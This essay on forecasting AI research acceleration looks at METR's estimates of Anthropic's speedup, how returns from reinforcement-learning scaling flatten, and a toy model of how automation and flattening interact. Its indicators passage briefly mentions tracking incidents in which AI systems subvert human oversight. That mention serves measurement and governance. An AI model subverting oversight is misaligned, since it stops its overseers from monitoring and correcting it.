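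METR worked with outside experts on such a definition for *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. They tried to define a "3X acceleration of progress" in terms of a faster pace of growth, so that every forecaster would be predicting the same event. A company could put a definition like this into a safety policy, but it would also have to say in advance which models and benchmarks count and which earlier period is the baseline. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 in METR's results shows how much those choices matter when someone makes them afterwards.

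*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues at GovAI, proposes tracking many indicators rather than relying on one index. These include how researchers spend their time, capital's share of the budget, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human oversight. The paper also proposes tracking whether AI speeds up capabilities work more than safety work, and whether oversight keeps up with the faster pace. Anthropic's discontinued check on how it divides its compute would have helped with the comparison between capabilities and safety. Companies already hold most of this information, and records of time and spending are more reliable than researchers' own sense of being faster. But none of the indicators converts neatly into a figure such as "twice as fast", so they would supplement a threshold like Anthropic's rather than replace it.

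Any of these measures would still need someone outside the company who can see the data. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that in August the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in governing Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the risk report but had not. After the November assessment, he endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the unredacted version. METR's agreement with Anthropic shows that a private arrangement can work, since METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose that redactions had occurred. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and the assessment appeared almost three months after the public statement it called into question.

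A policy could shorten that delay by stating in advance what the company must do while the evidence is unclear. If Anthropic had to act as soon as the 95% interval included a doubling, METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 would already require action. A rule that applied only once the whole interval lay above two would not take effect until the best estimate reached about 2.5, assuming the interval stayed equally wide in proportion. By then the company would probably have been past the threshold for months, with its researchers using each new model to build the next.

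## Whether two dates can describe automation and flattening returns

By autumn 2026, AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, while companies were running out of cheap ways to scale up reinforcement learning. In the two-date framing, these developments are in a race, and progress stalls if the gains from reinforcement learning flatten before AI takes over the research.

Both processes are real, and a forecaster who puts a date on each makes a claim that can be checked. A forecast that progress "may slow at some point" can hardly be wrong. Someone who expects returns to flatten in 2027 and automation to arrive in 2030 has predicted three years of slow progress, and by 2029 it will be fairly clear whether progress has slowed.

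The framing also separates futures that call for different plans. In spring 2026, Todd thought that an intelligence explosion was likely in three to four years if existing trends continued, and that an acceleration could bring it in one to two. A stall would push it back further. A government deciding how quickly to build up its oversight of AI companies would want to know which to expect.

Comparing two dates works only if the gains flatten at a definite time, automation happens at a definite time, and neither process affects the other.

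### How the gains from reinforcement learning fade

The rapid growth of reinforcement learning compute comes closest to having an end date. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's R1 model used about 6 × 10²³ operations for reinforcement learning, roughly a fifth as many as for pre-training. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ operations, about 170 times as many as R1's reinforcement learning. Tenfold growth every three to five months would close that gap in seven to eleven months, so the rapid phase should have ended around the start of 2026, though each tenfold increase might still add as much as before.

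The most pessimistic estimate of what each increase in computing power adds comes from *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a November 2025 essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He studied OpenAI's charts of how its reasoning models score on a mathematics competition. Giving a model 100 times as much computing power to think about each problem raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. A later chart covering both o1 and o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord's educated guess is that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

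Such increases added little to the cost of training at first. In Ord's example, raising reinforcement learning (RL) from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute makes the training run only about 9% more expensive. Once the two stages use equal compute, the next tenfold increase in RL makes the run 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025. Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind and might get one or two more jumps before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

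Ord's argument is about cost. The points on OpenAI's charts lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute still added about as much as the one before. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that a few points on a few charts are weak evidence, and that a better training method can make the line steeper. It cites an experiment in which a newer method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase as a common older one. If the line were twice as steep, Ord's 10,000-fold increase would become a hundredfold one. The experiment used much less compute than o1 or o3, so it can't correct the figure for those models, but it shows that a slope from 2024 may be a poor guide to later ones.

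The experiment comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study how these gains grow. They found that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of unseen test problems a model solves after training with an amount C of reinforcement learning compute. R rises from R₀ toward a ceiling, A. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the paper's best method, B was about 2, which gives these results.

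| Compute | Share of the possible gain | Added by the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Half of C_mid | 20% | 14 points |
| C_mid | 50% | 30 points |
| 2 × C_mid | 80% | 30 points |
| 4 × C_mid | 94% | 14 points |
| 8 × C_mid | 98% | 4 points |

If compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so the gain per doubling falls from 30 points to 4 within a year. Flattening on a single curve is therefore abrupt enough that a forecaster could reasonably give it a date.

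But each curve describes one model, trained by one method on one set of problems, and researchers can move to a higher curve. In one version of the training, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% of problems to 61%, although it made little difference to the same model after other improvements. Letting the model write longer chains of reasoning slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook a smaller one using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. A company whose gains are flattening may therefore be able to pay to start a new curve.

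It is also hard to predict when returns will start to flatten. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of one of Alibaba's Qwen models, one on mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus some coding. They fitted the scores with both an S-shaped curve and one that rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When training continued to almost twice the compute, the mathematics-only model stayed close to the steady rise, while the other model's scores flattened on several benchmarks and on average. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in chess experiments, because nobody can estimate the ceiling reliably until a run is long enough to approach it.

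These experiments suggest that the gains fade at different times in different domains. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together, performance in each subject followed its own predictable curve. Cheng and colleagues could predict later scores well in mathematics but much less reliably in coding and planning. Success in one domain was also a poor guide to others, since the same mathematics training had opposite effects on Qwen and Google's Gemma in many tasks outside mathematics. A company's models could therefore gain almost nothing more from mathematics problems while still improving quickly at operating software.

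Most of this evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading ones, whose developers publish little. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) is a partial exception. It reports that scores on the training problems rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and that scores on unseen tasks also rose smoothly. The gains had not flattened by the end of the run, but the Qwen experiment shows that they could still have flattened soon afterward.

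Overall progress need not slow even if the gains flatten in most domains. Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a 2025 forum post, that steady trends in AI consist of many separate advances, each of which looks exceptional to the people working on it. Companies keep moving effort to whatever looks most promising, and the trend would have slowed without new advances. He was answering people who expected better training tasks to push progress above the trend, but the argument also applies when a method's gains are shrinking.

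The events of 2026 are consistent with this. The rapid growth of reinforcement learning compute should have been ending by then, yet METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic may still have had room to scale up reinforcement learning, or other improvements may have more than made up for the slower growth in compute. A forecast that progress would slow in 2026 as reinforcement learning caught up with the rest of training would have been wrong.

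### How each process changes the other

Automation isn't a single event either. By autumn 2026, AI led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and had made its researchers several times faster, yet no system could do the whole job. A forecaster can still compare two dates by choosing one milestone and one definition of flattening, but the dates also depend on each other.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is one of the main ways companies improve their coding agents. The *Composer 2 technical report* from Cursor, which makes a programming tool, describes training a model in realistic sessions with the same tools it will have when customers use it. The next version started from the same open-source model, and Cursor's *Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement to more training, more complex training environments and new learning methods. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two new models,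 shows the benefit by plotting the score on a coding benchmark against the money spent on reinforcement learning, which came to $2.6 million for the larger model. If these gains had flattened early, coding agents would have taken longer to become useful in research.

Agents can in turn help create the material for further reinforcement learning. Models practise in training environments, which combine tasks with the tools for doing them and an automatic check of the result. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes training a model to operate computers. After each round, its developers used the new model to find tasks it could not yet solve and areas where it was weak, then changed the next round's training tasks accordingly.

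New environments seem to be especially valuable. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three ways to give an agent more training data: adding environments, adding tasks, and recording more attempts at tasks. Environments helped most and extra attempts least in all 21 settings tested. For one Llama model, the exponents that describe these returns were 0.36 for environments, 0.23 for tasks and 0.09 for attempts. So a company's gains should fade much sooner if it only records more attempts at its existing tasks than if it keeps building new environments.

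Building environments is expensive. In an article for Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. If agents can do some of this work well and cheaply, the same money buys more environments and the gains last longer. Greenblatt expected this effect to grow gradually. He saw no reason to expect a critical threshold, because AI systems can help people build mediocre environments before they can build good ones by themselves. In 2025 he thought AI was probably already helping, but he had seen little evidence that the help was speeding up progress.

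Agents can also improve the training methods. Khatri and colleagues could predict the second half of a long run from the first half, so researchers can tell fairly early whether a change is worth scaling up. That makes the work easier to check than most research, which makes it a good candidate for automation. But it still takes a lot of computing power. The whole study used at least four times as much chip time as its largest run.

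Better pre-training can also increase the gains from reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues pre-trained small models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to train them on chess puzzles. Models pre-trained on more games improved faster at the puzzles. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a model trained on mathematical text, and Cursor reports that better pre-training improves the results of reinforcement learning in its coding model. An agent that builds the data filter could therefore increase the gains from reinforcement learning without working on reinforcement learning itself.

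These links change how likely each combination of outcomes is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI research is automated by the end of 2029 and a 50% chance that the gains flatten by then. If the two were independent, the chance of flattening without automation would be 25%. If automation instead has only a 30% chance in the cases where the gains flatten, the chance of flattening without automation rises to 35%, and so does the chance of automation without flattening.

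This partly supports the two-date framing, because it makes both a clear stall and a clear acceleration more likely than if the dates were independent. A third link works against it, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so automation could also bring flattening forward. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, and a forecaster who gives two separate dates does not address the question.

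### A toy example over three years

A small invented model shows how the order of events can be less important than their size. Suppose progress in each year is:

progress = multiplier × (0.5 + reinforcement learning part)

The 0.5 stands for progress from other sources, such as better pre-training and more chips. The reinforcement learning part also starts at 0.5, so without AI help, progress in the first year is 1. The even split is a rough guess, which would be about right if reinforcement learning caused all of the near-doubling in how fast the best models have improved since 2024. The multiplier is how much AI speeds up overall progress.

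In every row below, the gains from reinforcement learning fade while people still do some of the research.

| Case | Reinforcement learning part, years 1 to 3 | Multiplier, years 1 to 3 | Progress, years 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp dates | 0.5, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Gradual change | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1.2, 1.6, 2.2 | 1.2, 1.2, 1.375 |
| AI help stays small | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 1.1, 0.83, 0.69 |
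| Flattening holds back AI help | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 | 1.2, 1.05, 0.94 |
| AI help delays flattening | 0.5, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.2, 1.6, 2.2 | 1.2, 1.36, 1.65 |

With sharp dates, the gains from reinforcement learning stop after the first year and automation has not arrived by the end of the third, so progress halves and stays at that level, as the two-date framing predicts. With gradual change, the gains fall by three-quarters over the three years, but progress holds steady and then rises because AI's help grows fast enough to make up for the loss. Someone who tracked only the pace of progress might not notice that the gains had flattened.

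If the multiplier stays at 1.1, progress falls by more than a third over the three years. The decline is smoother than with sharp dates, but the two-date picture is roughly right.

The last two rows add the links between the processes. If weaker gains from reinforcement learning make coding agents improve more slowly, the multiplier rises only to 1.5 and progress slows by about a fifth. If agents instead build environments that sustain the gains, progress speeds up by more than a third. Both rows start from the same first year, so a forecaster with only that year's data could not tell which was coming.

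The result also depends on how much of progress comes from reinforcement learning. If it supplies half, losing all of it halves progress, so AI's help has to double to compensate. If reinforcement learning supplied 80% of progress at the start, the multipliers in the gradual case would give 1.2, 0.96 and 0.88, so progress would slow. People who disagree about whether flattening would matter may therefore disagree more about this share than about any date.

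At Anthropic, the multiplier in autumn 2026 was probably well above 1.1. The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 would put the company near the second year of the gradual case. If AI caused less than half of the acceleration, the estimate would be below 1.45, which would fit the row where flattening holds back AI help. Whether the multiplier keeps rising matters more than its current level, and depends on how soon chips or the remaining human work hold research back. There is much less evidence about other companies.

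### When two dates are enough

Two dates are a reasonable summary if AI adds little to research until shortly before it can do all of it, and if reinforcement learning accounts for most progress and its returns fade quickly. Two dates can also be good enough when they are far apart. Someone who expects returns to flatten in 2028 and research to be automated in 2045 will get the broad picture right even if each process takes several years, provided that partial automation adds little in between. When both processes are under way at once, as they seem to have been in 2026, knowing which will finish first is little help in predicting the pace of progress in the meantime.

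A forecaster would do better to name a milestone, estimate how much overall progress has sped up when the gains flatten, and give a range for each. The forecaster also has to define flattening, for example as the point where another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves performance on unseen coding tasks by a quarter as much as it did in 2025.

A hypothetical forecast might put the Automated Coder in 2028, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2032, and the speedup at flattening at 2.2, with a range from 1.3 to 3.5. If the gains have faded as much in other domains, the toy model converts those speedups into a rate of progress about 1.4 times what it would have been with no AI help and no flattening, with a range from 0.8 to 2.2. The forecaster therefore expects faster progress but allows for a slowdown. A forecast of only two dates, in the same order, would have predicted just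 the slowdown.

A forecast in this form is also easier to act on. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to prepare for a range of scenarios and to decide in advance what evidence would make them change course. Their examples of such evidence include AI systems that complete, by themselves, software projects lasting several weeks, and the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. Governments could also use the speedup at flattening as evidence. If the gains from reinforcement learning were fading, a government could plan for slower progress if the speedup was still only 1.2, but would have little reason to expect a pause if it had already passed 2.

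Companies could check for flattening as Khatri and Cheng did, by fitting a curve to the first part of a training run in each domain and checking whether later results fall below it. Outsiders mostly can't do this, because companies seldom publish how much compute they used to produce their curves. OpenAI's original chart for o1 had no numbers on its compute axis, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's estimate of the company's speedup. A government using this kind of forecast would have to get both the compute and speedup figures from the companies.
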